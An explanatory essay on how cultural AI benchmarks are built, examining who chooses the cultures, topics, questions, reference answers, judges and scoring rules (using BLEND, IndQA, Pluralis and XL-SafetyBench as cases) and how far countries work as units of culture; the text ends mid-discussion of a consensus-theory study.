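# Who decides what counts as a culture in AI benchmarks, and how evaluation can reproduce the imbalance it measures

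## What has to be decided before culture can be scored?

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. One of the best known, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model answers each problem, a program checks whether the answer exactly matches a stored one, and the share of matches is the model's score. The stored answer is called the reference answer, or "ground truth". Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that developers use scores to guide their work, companies use them to choose models, and journalists report them as the state of AI.

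A cultural benchmark scores how much a model knows about one or more cultures, how well it fits them, or how it treats them. Researchers build these benchmarks because language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from English text but have users everywhere. As a result, a model's performance can vary widely between cultures. In *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked sixteen models questions about everyday life. The models averaged 79.22% correct for the United States, in English, and 12.18% for Ethiopia, in Amharic.

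Before a benchmark can produce a figure like 12.18% for culture, somebody has to decide several things, including whose culture to test. Arithmetic word problems don't require a choice about whose arithmetic to use.

### One question, six decisions

*Common to Whom?* (2026), a study of everyday cultural knowledge across the regions of India, includes the question "What foods are eaten during festivals?" To score a model's answer, a designer has to decide whose festivals the question is about (the unit), whether to cover food and festivals at all (the topics or dimensions), how to word the question (the item), which answers are right (the reference answers), who or what compares the model's answer with them (the judge) and how to combine the marks into an overall score (the combination). Myung and colleagues published their choices at each step for BLEND, so we can work out how the festival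 question would be treated there.

Thirteen of BLEND's sixteen units are countries; the other three are West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. BLEND therefore treats festival food in Assam as part of a distinct culture, but has no entry for India as a whole. Ethiopia gets one list of answers, although its Christians and Muslims keep different festivals. BLEND's team wanted to cover both well-documented and poorly documented languages and to include a native speaker from each place, though it relied on a South Korean researcher for North Korea. The list of cultures therefore depends partly on who could join the team. Countries are a common unit, but a contested one because a single country can contain many ways of life.

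The festival question would fit easily into BLEND's six topics. Of its 500 question templates, 105 concern food and 92 concern holidays, celebrations and leisure. It has no topic for burial or prayer. Other designers start from cultural dimensions, which are scales, such as individualism to collectivism, on which researchers place whole groups. A benchmark built this way would leave out the dish and might instead include a question about whether a son who skips the family feast to work has done wrong.

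At least two native annotators per place (people paid or asked to write, answer or label items) wrote ten to fifteen questions on each topic, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. The researchers then deleted duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, including any with a proper noun from a single place. This filter keeps "What do people eat at festivals?" but removes "What do people eat at Meskel?", which names an Ethiopian feast. The filter is useful because only shared questions allow a direct comparison between places, but it makes customs without a counterpart elsewhere hard to include.

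Five annotators per place usually supplied the answers, up to three each, and the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five on average. Asked about street food, all five Mexican annotators wrote tacos, while the British annotators gave two votes each to kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips. The short-answer version accepts any answer an annotator gave, but the multiple-choice version accepts only the one with the most votes. A festival dish that one annotator in five named, perhaps because her family belongs to a minority, therefore counts as correct in the short-answer version but cannot be the correct option in the multiple-choice version. The multiple-choice version also drops a question for all sixteen places if a single annotator anywhere marked it as not applicable to their culture.

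Native annotators sometimes disagree so sharply that a majority vote is not worth following. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic annotators rated the cultural appropriateness of model responses from 1 to 5, and each of the fifty most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. The researchers chose those fifty for their disagreement, so they are little evidence of how common such splits are. Still, giving any of them a single score means overruling some native annotators.

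Benchmark designers must also decide how to judge answers. *Common to Whom?* accepts "sweets" but not "celebration" as an answer to the festival question, and treats "Diwali" and "Deepawali" as the same festival. BLEND scores short answers with a program that reduces words to their stems and looks for them among the annotators' answers, though Myung and colleagues admit that it misses some correct replies. Other benchmarks use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Such a judge can accept "laddu" as a sweet only if it has learned that a laddu is one.

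Someone has to decide how to combine the marks, because the mix of topics can differ between countries. The multiple-choice version of BLEND has 3,699 items for Iran, 2,135 of them on holidays and leisure, and 1,942 for the United States, 500 of them on that topic. If every item counts equally, the topic makes up 58% of the Iranian score and 26% of the American one. A single score for all sixteen places would also require deciding how much weight to give each place. Branford and Kraft cite an experiment by Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi in which plain averaging over categories of unequal size obscured weaknesses in the small ones.

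### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have long had to measure things like democracy or ideology, which nobody can observe directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their frameworks to AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is the whole spread of meanings that people attach to a word. For culture these include heritage, manners and a way of life.
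- The systematised concept is an explicit definition, which fixes what observable things count as evidence and how they combine.
- The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as questions, guidelines for annotators and scoring rules.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

Systematisation turns the background concept into a definition, operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, and application uses the instrument to produce the numbers. Interrogation is the process of reviewing all of this to check whether the numbers mean what they should.

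Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. The designers choose the groups, search the research literature for linguistic patterns that mark such text (likening a group to an animal, for instance), and define the measure as the sum of the counts of each pattern. They choose annotators and write guidelines only after these steps. Wallach and colleagues note that choosing the groups already gives lower priority to those left out and may reinforce existing inequities.

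In this chain, the unit and the topics belong to the systematised concept, while the items, the reference answers and the judge belong to the instrument. Combination belongs to both, since its rule is part of the definition and the code that carries out the rule is part of the instrument. The division is not quite clean, because some scoring choices also define culture. BLEND's two formats, for example, imply opposite answers to whether a dish belongs to a culture's festivals if one person in five names it. Wallach and colleagues find such implicit definitions typical of machine learning, where researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument.

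Turning a definition into code affects who can take part. Someone who has never read code can object to a definition of festival food that leaves out fasting dishes, but would have a hard time finding the same omission in a script that matches strings.

Wallach and colleagues also discuss the reply that current evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them. BLEND offers some support for this reply, since scores in its two formats correlate at 0.93 on average across places. A reader who only wants to know where models are weakest can probably use either format. But both formats use the same topics, question writers, annotators and sixteen places, and the correlation cannot validate anything they share.

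A test has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds. The team filtered 46,114 papers from leading conferences by keyword and with a language model, and 29 experts then chose which of the remaining papers to include and reviewed them. Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the thing being measured has many possible definitions or no clear one. About 59% of the benchmarks therefore had a contested definition or none. Just over half (53.4%) came with some evidence of construct validity, and the designers of 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

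These percentages depend on reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Nearly every definition of culture is contested, so using a contested one is not a failing. Bean and colleagues advise designers to state their definition anyway and to say what it leaves out.

### Proxies in place of definitions

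Research on culture has mostly not followed that advice. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, read 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. At most, the papers described it very generally, as something like a group's way of life. Instead, they used proxies, which are easily recorded things that stand in for culture. Demographic proxies identify the people, for example by country or religion, and semantic proxies identify the subject matter, such as food or etiquette. A question about festivals in a particular country uses one of each.

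Region was a demographic proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35 and both together in 17. Adilazuarda and colleagues argue that the range of proxies follows Western debates about diversity and inclusion, and so misses categories such as caste that may matter more elsewhere. They still call using proxies a "wholly sensible" strategy, because culture is hard to define simply and a dataset has to contain something concrete, but they ask researchers to acknowledge which facet of culture a dataset captures.

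*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a larger and later survey, found the same narrowness. It classified 378 papers and found that the main proxy for culture was language in 72.8%, geography in 22.2% and something else in 5%. The two surveys counted differently and covered different kinds of paper, so comparing them does not establish a shift from region to language. Chakraborty and colleagues also found that dataset builders seldom draw on social-science theories or value surveys, and they suspect that builders give up conceptual rigour for convenience and scale.

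Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers, and in roughly 37% the researchers conceded that their proxy for culture was too narrow or too coarse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of the field's goal would be better described as localisation, which means fitting a system to its users in a given setting, than as cultural competence. BLEND's festival question suits that goal reasonably well. It tests whether a model knows what people in a place commonly eat, which is worth knowing even if the answer isn't treated as the culture itself.

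Proxies settle who and what a benchmark covers. They leave open what a model should be able to do with the material, and here benchmarks differ a good deal. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, distinguish four framings:

- Culture as knowledge is a matter of facts and traditions, and the test is whether the model can name the festival dish.
- Culture as preference is a matter of shared values. The model might have to judge whether a guest may refuse the dish. NormAd, which covers everyday etiquette in 75 countries, is a benchmark of this kind.
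- Culture as dynamics is something people do in a situation. Here the interest is in how the model handles a conversation in which a host presses food on a guest who is fasting.
- Culture as bias concerns stereotypes, for instance whether the model assumes that people who eat the dish are poor or backward. BBQ, a set of questions designed to bring out stereotyped answers, belongs here.

AlKhamissi and colleagues judge that most prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge and preference, though they base this on twenty benchmarks they picked by hand. Preference benchmarks often borrow scales and theories from psychology, many of which psychologists built by studying WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) populations. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise MoralBench, a set of ethical dilemmas, for using a theory developed from such samples.

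Chakraborty and colleagues sorted their papers from the bottom up and arrived at nine "cultural capabilities" rather than four, among them translation that keeps cultural nuance and the ability to help with teaching. Under either scheme, a model that can name every festival dish in BLEND may still handle etiquette poorly, and a score labelled only "culture" does not distinguish the two abilities.

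### Unequal say

Each of the six decisions gives someone a say in how culture is scored. Epistemic imbalance is an unequal say over what counts as knowledge, a relevant question or a correct answer. The term leaves open whether this inequality wrongs anyone.

An imbalance in who decides what a benchmark contains is different from a gap in its scores. If only Americans wrote a test about Ethiopia and the United States, including the answers, a model might still do equally well on both halves. There would be no gap, but the imbalance would be about as great as it could be. BLEND's scores differ widely between places, even though people from each place wrote questions and usually five people from each place answered them. Any imbalance in BLEND must therefore come from other decisions, such as who chose the places and topics. One source, according to Myung and colleagues, is that most of the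 language experts who helped build the benchmark were academics proficient in English, who may not fully represent the population of each country.

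## Who makes these decisions?

The researchers who design a benchmark usually make the first decisions, which limit what later contributors can do. BLEND's annotators, for example, wrote questions on six topics that the research team had already chosen. AI companies build some benchmarks themselves and choose which scores to publish when they release a model. Funders determine which projects can pay annotators. Peer reviewers and leaderboards (public rankings of models by score) influence which benchmarks people use.

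### The makers of popular benchmarks

The most detailed evidence about the people who make these decisions concerns general benchmarks. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examines tests in which a model answers questions, sometimes about a passage of text. The makers of these tests decide whose facts count as general knowledge, even though nobody labels the tests "cultural".

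To find popular benchmarks, the team started from Papers with Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning datasets, and took the 20 most-cited question-answering benchmarks with active leaderboards. They then listed the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models' answers, and the 20 most-liked language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They counted how often each benchmark appeared in the 40 reports on these models and added the ten most frequent that were not already on the list. The resulting 30 include GSM8K and MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions. Because the team selected benchmarks using citations, leaderboards and developers' own reports, the sample consists of tests that the field takes seriously.

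The first author and one of twelve outside coders then read each of the 30 papers and answered the same questionnaire about it. Their agreement was good (0.78 out of 1). People had annotated 29 of the 30 benchmarks, but 17 papers had no information about the annotators, and 15 gave no criteria for recruiting them. Kraft and colleagues found no paper that reported annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Four gave a country or region, always the United States, Canada or North America in general.

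Half of the benchmarks relied on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey by Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, which found that 75% of Mechanical Turk workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Those figures are old, but they are still relevant because many of these benchmarks are old too.

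Authorship was also concentrated in two Seattle institutions. Thirteen of the 30 papers had an author from the Allen Institute for AI, and eight had one from the University of Washington. No team cited better representation of people as a reason for building its benchmark. Two thirds of the papers use the word "diverse" or "diversity", but to describe things like topics or vocabulary, never demographics. All but one of the benchmarks are in English only, and just 12 of the 30 teams stated which language they used.

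For 20 of the datasets, Kraft and colleagues also measured the content. They linked the people, places and events in the questions and answers to entries in Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database that is a sister project of Wikipedia, and looked up each entry's gender, occupation, religion and location. They found these skews:

- Every benchmark built from Wikipedia had a marked surplus of men. One of them, DROP, uses passages about American football and history. Two tests of common sense, WinoGrande and HellaSwag, came closest to balance.
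- Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most frequent religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data.
- Most coordinates lay in North America and Western Europe. The United States made up 56% of the named locations in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, and the United Kingdom another 9%.

Wikidata is itself skewed, and some of that skew must have affected these results. Its volunteers have written many more entries about men than about women, and they cover Western people and places more thoroughly. The count leaves out anyone who has no entry or whose entry lists no religion. For HotpotQA, the religion figures rest on 541 labels for 22,189 entities, so they depend heavily on whose religion volunteers have recorded.

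The linking can also go wrong. GSM8K's word problems are mostly about invented people with ordinary first names, yet the software identified 480 real people in them. It probably matched some of those names to famous people. If so, the athletic occupations that Kraft and colleagues found among GSM8K's men, and the entertainment roles among its women, reflect Wikidata more than the word problems.

A simpler count avoids this difficulty. In CommonsenseQA, 179 questions contain "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contain "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The gender skew is therefore not just a product of the method, at least in that dataset.

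Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the makers' backgrounds caused the skews, because so few teams had disclosed who their annotators were. A team from anywhere that took its questions from English Wikipedia would probably have reproduced much of the same pattern.

### Few datasets, from few places

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) had already documented this kind of concentration across machine learning, including computer vision. Koch, Denton and colleagues used the Papers with Code records to trace more than half of all dataset uses to datasets from twelve institutions, among them Stanford, Microsoft and Princeton.

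Later work has mostly counted datasets rather than institutions. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), the top 22% of language datasets first recorded in 2018 were used in as many papers as the rest combined. *DataFinder* (2023) covers several research fields, and in each, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used one of the five most popular. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of research on systems that suggest products or films, also reports this pattern. None of these three studies updates the figure for the twelve institutions. The Seattle counts come closer, but they cover only 30 benchmarks.

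Reusing a popular dataset makes sense because it allows comparison with earlier results. A new benchmark from a less prominent group has no earlier results to compare with, which makes it hard for the benchmark to catch on. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, write that locally built benchmarks often fail to influence the development of leading models, and attribute this to the builders' differing approaches and inconsistent standards.

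Peer reviewers could in principle demand better-justified choices from everyone, but those at leading conferences evidently didn't insist on clear definitions. The benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came from papers these conferences had accepted, yet most had a contested definition or none.

### Annotators work to instructions

Local annotators have less control than one might expect. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada studied outsourced data work on three platforms serving Venezuela and at a company in Argentina. They examined 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients.

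They found that clients wrote their own view of the world into the instructions. The software offered workers only the client's categories, and performance metrics rewarded the answers the client expected. Workers who depended on the income had little reason to object. A dataset can therefore carry a client's assumptions even if the client never labelled anything. The jobs were general data work, not cultural benchmarking, so the finding applies here by analogy. Instructions are also useful, because answers are hard to compare when people understand the task differently.

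*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) attempts to measure whose judgements end up in datasets. The researchers had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries re-label existing items, judging whether behaviour was socially acceptable or whether text was hateful. They then compared each group's ratings with the original labels and with the outputs of models. The match was closest for Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and weakest for groups such as non-binary people and non-native English speakers. The volunteers joined through a website, so they are not representative of their countries' populations.

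More recent studies suggest something similar, at least for hate speech. Parrish and colleagues cite *Multi3Hate* (2025), in which Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher had annotators from five countries judge the same memes. Their judgements differed substantially, and models that read both images and text agreed most with the American annotators. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech, even though they shared a language.

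### Who chose the categories in three recent benchmarks?

Three recent cultural benchmarks all employ people from the places they cover, but these people had very different amounts of say.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages. Pluralis v0.1 has 6,448 prompts for six places in Asia, each a short text paired with a picture. It belongs to the safety-testing programme of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. According to MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026), such a benchmark is needed because models give better answers about the Global North than about the Global South. The third benchmark, *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), has a cultural part with 100 scenarios for each of ten countries. Each scenario hides a breach of local custom or law inside an ordinary request.

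| | IndQA | Pluralis v0.1 | XL-SafetyBench (cultural part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Ten subject areas | Ten causes of offence, which grew from two starting categories | Six areas of custom and law, which the authors fixed for all countries |
| Who wrote the items | 261 Indian experts | Regional teams, including vendors' workers and volunteers | Language models; two native speakers per country rejected and ranked candidates |
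| Who judges a model's response | A model, using the experts' criteria | Local annotators for a sample, then several models | A model |
| What the builders leave out | Who set the subject areas; which partners recruited the experts | Why these six places; which models they tested and used as judges | How they arrived at the six categories |

OpenAI says it chose India because roughly one billion people there don't use English as their primary language, the country has 22 official languages, and it is ChatGPT's second-largest market. The experts, who include a chess grandmaster and a Tamil writer who is also a caste-equity activist, drew on their own regions and specialties to draft the questions, wrote ideal answers and set the marking criteria.

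OpenAI then tested each question on its own strongest models and kept only the questions that most of them failed. It did this to leave room to measure progress, but it also dropped questions that experts thought important if enough of its models answered them correctly. OpenAI warns that this filter could put its models at a disadvantage against competitors'.

The categories in Pluralis came from a more open process, based on annotators' explanations, in their own words, of why each prompt was culturally sensitive. Parrish and colleagues began with two categories, religious insensitivity and insensitivity to norms and traditions, and had a language model assign each explanation to one of them or to "other". They turned recurring themes in "other" into new categories and repeated the process until fewer than 50 explanations remained there. The final list includes sovereignty and national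 identity, and tensions between communities.

They designed this procedure to avoid imposing a Western scheme, and local people supplied the raw material. But a language model sorted it, and two of the categories were set before the sorting began. If the model put an unfamiliar kind of offence under "religious insensitivity", nobody looking through the "other" pile would have seen it. The prompts also had to fit sentence templates such as "Should I ...?" from MSTS, an earlier safety test that Parrish had helped write.

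Pluralis documents its annotators in more detail than most of the 30 popular benchmarks, so the gaps are easier to see. All eight Hindi and Tamil raters in India were Hindu. The raters in Singapore worked in Malay and Tamil, so the benchmark leaves out the city's Chinese majority, an omission Parrish and colleagues acknowledge. The annotators for the Korean-language prompts were nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students.

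Following MLCommons policy, the researchers withhold the names of the models they tested and the models that acted as judges. Keeping the judges secret makes it harder for developers to tune a model to score well with them. But some of the researchers work for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and without the names, readers cannot tell whether any researcher's employer made one of the models.

Native speakers had the least say in XL-SafetyBench. Choi and colleagues fixed six categories: gifts and symbolic taboos, food and hospitality, death and mourning, public conduct, hierarchy and forms of address, and legal traps. An OpenAI model with web search proposed 15 local sensitivities per category (20 for the legal one), and a Google model screened them. Two native speakers per country then rejected or ranked what was left. An Anthropic model wrote most of the later material, which placed each chosen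 sensitivity in longer scenarios, and the same two people ranked those scenarios.

The native speakers could veto a false or outdated taboo, which is a useful safeguard against stereotypes, but they could not add one. A custom that the model had not found on the web, or that fell outside the six categories, therefore could not be included. In community-led projects, local people may also choose the topics. All 20 native speakers had at least a bachelor's degree, and half were co-authors. Choi and colleagues concede that such an educated group may not represent every perspective, and that their ten countries over-represent Western Europe. The advantage of their approach is a uniform procedure that produced 1,000 scenarios with only 20 annotators.

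The people who build cultural benchmarks also form a fairly small circle. Alice Oh of KAIST, a South Korean university, co-wrote both BLEND and Pluralis, and Eugenia Kim of Microsoft co-wrote both Pluralis and XL-SafetyBench. The circle extends beyond the West, but a few people's ideas about how to divide up culture can shape several benchmarks.

### Proving the work in English first

*Culture is Everywhere*, which Alice Oh also co-wrote, argues that researchers outside the English-speaking world have to engage with English tasks before the field takes their work seriously.

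The pressure, as they describe it, comes from treating English as a universal baseline. Results about English are taken as results about language in general, but results about Korean are not. The linguist Emily Bender has long objected to this habit, and under the "Bender Rule" researchers should name the language they study even when it is English. Someone with a question about Korean therefore has to either build datasets in both languages or establish the task in English before turning to Korean.

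Both options take extra work, and the second can remove the problem the researchers set out to study. Oh and colleagues give the example of working out from a dialogue how the speakers are related. This is difficult in Korean because speakers often omit the subject of a sentence and use terms of address with particular social meanings. An English version would lack much of what made the task worth studying. If many researchers adapt their work this way, the field ends up with questions that suit English.

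The argument is plausible, but Oh and colleagues make it in a position paper, without a survey of researchers or a comparison of how reviewers treat English and non-English submissions. The dominance of English among the 30 popular benchmarks fits their account, but it also fits a simpler one, that most researchers and users of these tests work in English anyway. BLEND shows that a team led from South Korea can publish a multilingual benchmark at a leading conference, but the team produced the questions in English as well as in the local languages, which is the double work that Oh and colleagues describe.

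English also serves as a practical common language. OpenAI supplies English translations of IndQA's questions so that outsiders can check them. In Pluralis, the regional teams first wrote their prompts in English, to keep them comparable, and then translated them, even though Parrish and colleagues call their method "culture-first". The Korean team found this limiting and added 150 prompts rewritten from a Korean speaker's point of view, with local vocabulary and realistic social situations. Parrish and colleagues kept these prompts for their quality, although including them made the benchmark less uniform.

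### Who pays

Mihalcea and colleagues argue that who funds AI affects which cultures and languages receive attention, though they do not measure where the money went. In their account, companies expect more profit from rich countries and major languages. Governments support technology that promises economic or military advantage, and some cannot afford much research. Philanthropists can pay for what the market neglects, but they must weigh AI against other needs, such as direct aid.

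OpenAI gave market size as one reason for starting its benchmarks with India. Oh and colleagues acknowledge a South Korean government grant, which helped to pay for their critique of the field's reliance on English. Employees of Singapore's media and technology regulator and of South Korea's AI safety institute helped write Pluralis, whose acknowledgements name no funder. Languages with neither a large market nor government support depend much more on philanthropy.

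The largest philanthropic effort among these examples is the joint language commitment of 2026. Its goal, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, is to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years. The listed partners include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, Senegal's telecommunications ministry, and African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

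The partners plan to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". They could probably do it, because several model-makers are partners, and a test those companies agree to report would matter at once. That could solve the trouble locally built benchmarks have had getting noticed. It would also give the coalition a large say over what counts as serving a language well. Its statement mentions the needs of farmers, teachers, students and health workers, which suggests the tests would cover practical information more than, say, religious life or humour.

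The Gates Foundation and its partners promise local ownership and say that communities should be able to lead. They do not say how much money each partner will contribute, or who will decide which languages come first, which tasks the benchmarks include and whose answers count as correct. A company that joins may therefore help choose the benchmarks used to test its own models.

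## What is lost when a country stands for a culture?

Cultural benchmarks usually treat countries as cultures, whoever designs them. Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 36% used nationality to divide people into cultures. The practice continues in the CultureLens dataset, described in *The Culture Within* (2026), which covers 75 countries. It has one entry for India and one for Tonga, which has about 100,000 people.

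There are practical reasons to let a country stand for a culture. The World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, work and trust, publishes its results by country, so benchmark builders can use them as reference answers. Recruitment sites let researchers filter annotators by nationality. Countries are also easier to count than cultures, which have no agreed list, so a reader can check a benchmark's claim to cover 75 countries.

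A better reason for using countries to represent cultures is that people who grow up under the same institutions might well come to share values. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) point out in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that schools, media and political institutions have tended to stop at national borders.

### When a language picks the country

Language is the other common unit, and designers often use it to choose the country. For *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, the researchers began with Mandarin, Spanish and English because so many people speak them, and picked China, Spain and the United States to stand for them. Mexico has more than twice as many Spanish speakers as Spain. The researchers later added Mexico and the United Kingdom, but Germany is still the only country standing for German.

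According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the benchmark LLM-GLOBE treats Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture". That label poorly fits Arabic speakers in Morocco or Paris, and most people in Middle Eastern countries such as Iran, Israel and Turkey speak other languages.

*SeaExam and SeaBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark SeaExam, which has 5,451 school exam questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese and a separate score for each language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticise SeaExam for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, but this appears to be a mistake. SeaExam does rely on proxies, since each language stands for one country and the content comes from official exams. In Indonesia, where people speak hundreds of languages, that content is what the state wants pupils to know.

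Still, national material can be clearly better than the translated material it replaces. Liu and colleagues compared SeaExam and translated MMLU questions with 4,658 queries that real users had typed to chatbots in the three languages. The SeaExam questions resembled the queries more closely.

Language is also a weak signal to the model being tested. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange, but it answers green, the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, gave seven models two-option questions in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali without naming a place. They also asked the questions in English with a line saying where the user lived. Accuracy was usually more than ten percentage points higher with the English version,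 and 68 points higher for one small model on the Bengali set. Some of the gain may come from the models' better English.

A benchmark that asks its questions in Bengali can give a model a different score from one that names Bangladesh. It is also unclear which country a model should infer from the language, since a question in French may come from Dakar or Montreal. But when Veselovsky and colleagues had models write short stories, naming the country made the stories more alike and more stereotyped.

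### India in five regions

*Common to Whom?* shows the regional differences that a single national answer hides. Its researchers divided India into five regions and asked five people from each the same 611 questions. They recorded an answer for a region only if at least four of the five people agreed, and they kept the 515 questions on which at least one region had an answer. All five regions had an answer to 132 of these questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of those 132, or 39.4%.

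Asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the North, West and Centre of India said Diwali, people in the East said Durga Puja, and people in the South said Diwali and Pongal. A benchmark that accepts only "Diwali" as the Indian answer would mark Durga Puja wrong.

The 39.4% figure may make India look more divided than it is. Any two regions agreed on 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered. The matching rule was also strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics. Nobody asked people in Nepal or Bangladesh the same questions, so the results don't show whether India's regions resemble one another more than they resemble those neighbours.

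Agreement depended heavily on the topic. The five regions agreed on 22.6% of questions about traffic and transport and 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. Both percentages are out of all questions on the topic, including those on which some region had no answer. Everyone knew that tinted car windows are not allowed, which is a national rule, but harvest games meant bull-taming in the South and kite flying in the Centre.

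*Common to Whom?* also found a regional bias in the models that a single score for India would not reveal. The researchers turned 79 of the questions into multiple-choice items, with the regions' answers as the options, and named no region. Eight models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose answers from Central and North India 30% to 40% more often than expected, and answers from the East and West less often.

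People within a region also differ in culture. A Muslim family in Lucknow, India, may share more festival dishes with a Muslim family in Lahore, Pakistan, than with the Hindu family next door. Culture can also vary by class, even within one building. Taras and colleagues remark that the culture of a company's basement mailroom may be very different from that of its executive suite.

### How much variation lies between countries?

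For values, researchers have measured how well countries work as units. Taras and colleagues set two conditions for using a country as a proxy: its residents must have similar values, and those values must differ from the values of people elsewhere. One number combines both conditions. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is: it is the average squared distance from the mean. The total variance in a population can be split into variance between countries (how far each country's average lies from the overall average) and variance within countries (how far people lie from their own country's average). The share that lies between countries is then

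between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + within-country variance).

Suppose four people in each of two countries rate the importance of obeying one's parents from 1 to 10. In country A they answer 2, 4, 6 and 8, averaging 5. In country B they answer 4, 6, 8 and 10, averaging 7. The overall average is 6, and each country's average is 1 away from it, so the between-country variance is 1² = 1. Within each country, people are 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from their country's average, so the within-country variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) ÷ 4 = 5. Differences between the countries therefore account for 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, of the total variance.

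If everyone in A had answered 5 and everyone in B had answered 7, a table of national averages would look the same, but the share would be 100%. With the original answers, nationality is a poor guide to any one person. Of the 16 possible pairs of one person from A and one from B, the person from B values obedience more in ten, less in three and equally in three.

Real figures are closer to the first case. Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used the value scales of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, and found that about 80% of the variation lay within countries and about 20% between them. They also cite lower figures for the share between countries. Hofstede reported that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in answers to his survey, and Gerhart and Fang's reanalysis of his data put the share at 1% to 7%, depending on the question.

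These figures measure different things. Each data point in the 558 studies was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes the differences between people in the same sample, so country should account for less than 20% of the variation among individuals. Hofstede's 4.2% is for individuals, but single survey answers are very noisy. That noise counts as variation within countries, which lowers the share attributed to country.

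Taras and colleagues also had to pool places with little data, such as the Arab countries and most of Africa, into single units. Differences between Egypt and Saudi Arabia would have counted as variation inside one "country". Pooling therefore makes countries look like somewhat worse units of culture than they are.

Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions, social classes, and free and oppressed societies than of countries. Professions and classes cut across borders, but political freedom is a property of a country in their data, so grouping people by it only sorts countries into groups.

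The 80% figure describes Hofstede's values and cannot be applied to everything that benchmarks call culture. Taras and colleagues acknowledge that country may be the best proxy for language, customs or artefacts. For festival food, the Indian evidence is more relevant than theirs.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence as highly important. Only conformity values were good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning.

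Countries can be poor units for comparing cultures because people everywhere largely agree, not only because compatriots disagree. A benchmark that scores a model's fit with each country's view of autonomy would barely distinguish between countries, while one about obedience and rule-following would distinguish them better.

Even an accurate national answer leaves out how many people share it. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, studied this with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It measures how strongly people's answers correlate, estimates the group's shared answer (giving more weight to people who agree with the rest), and calculates how much of the variation one shared pattern explains. They applied it to World Values Survey answers from ten countries on twelve topics, and to answers from ten models prompted to respond for each country.

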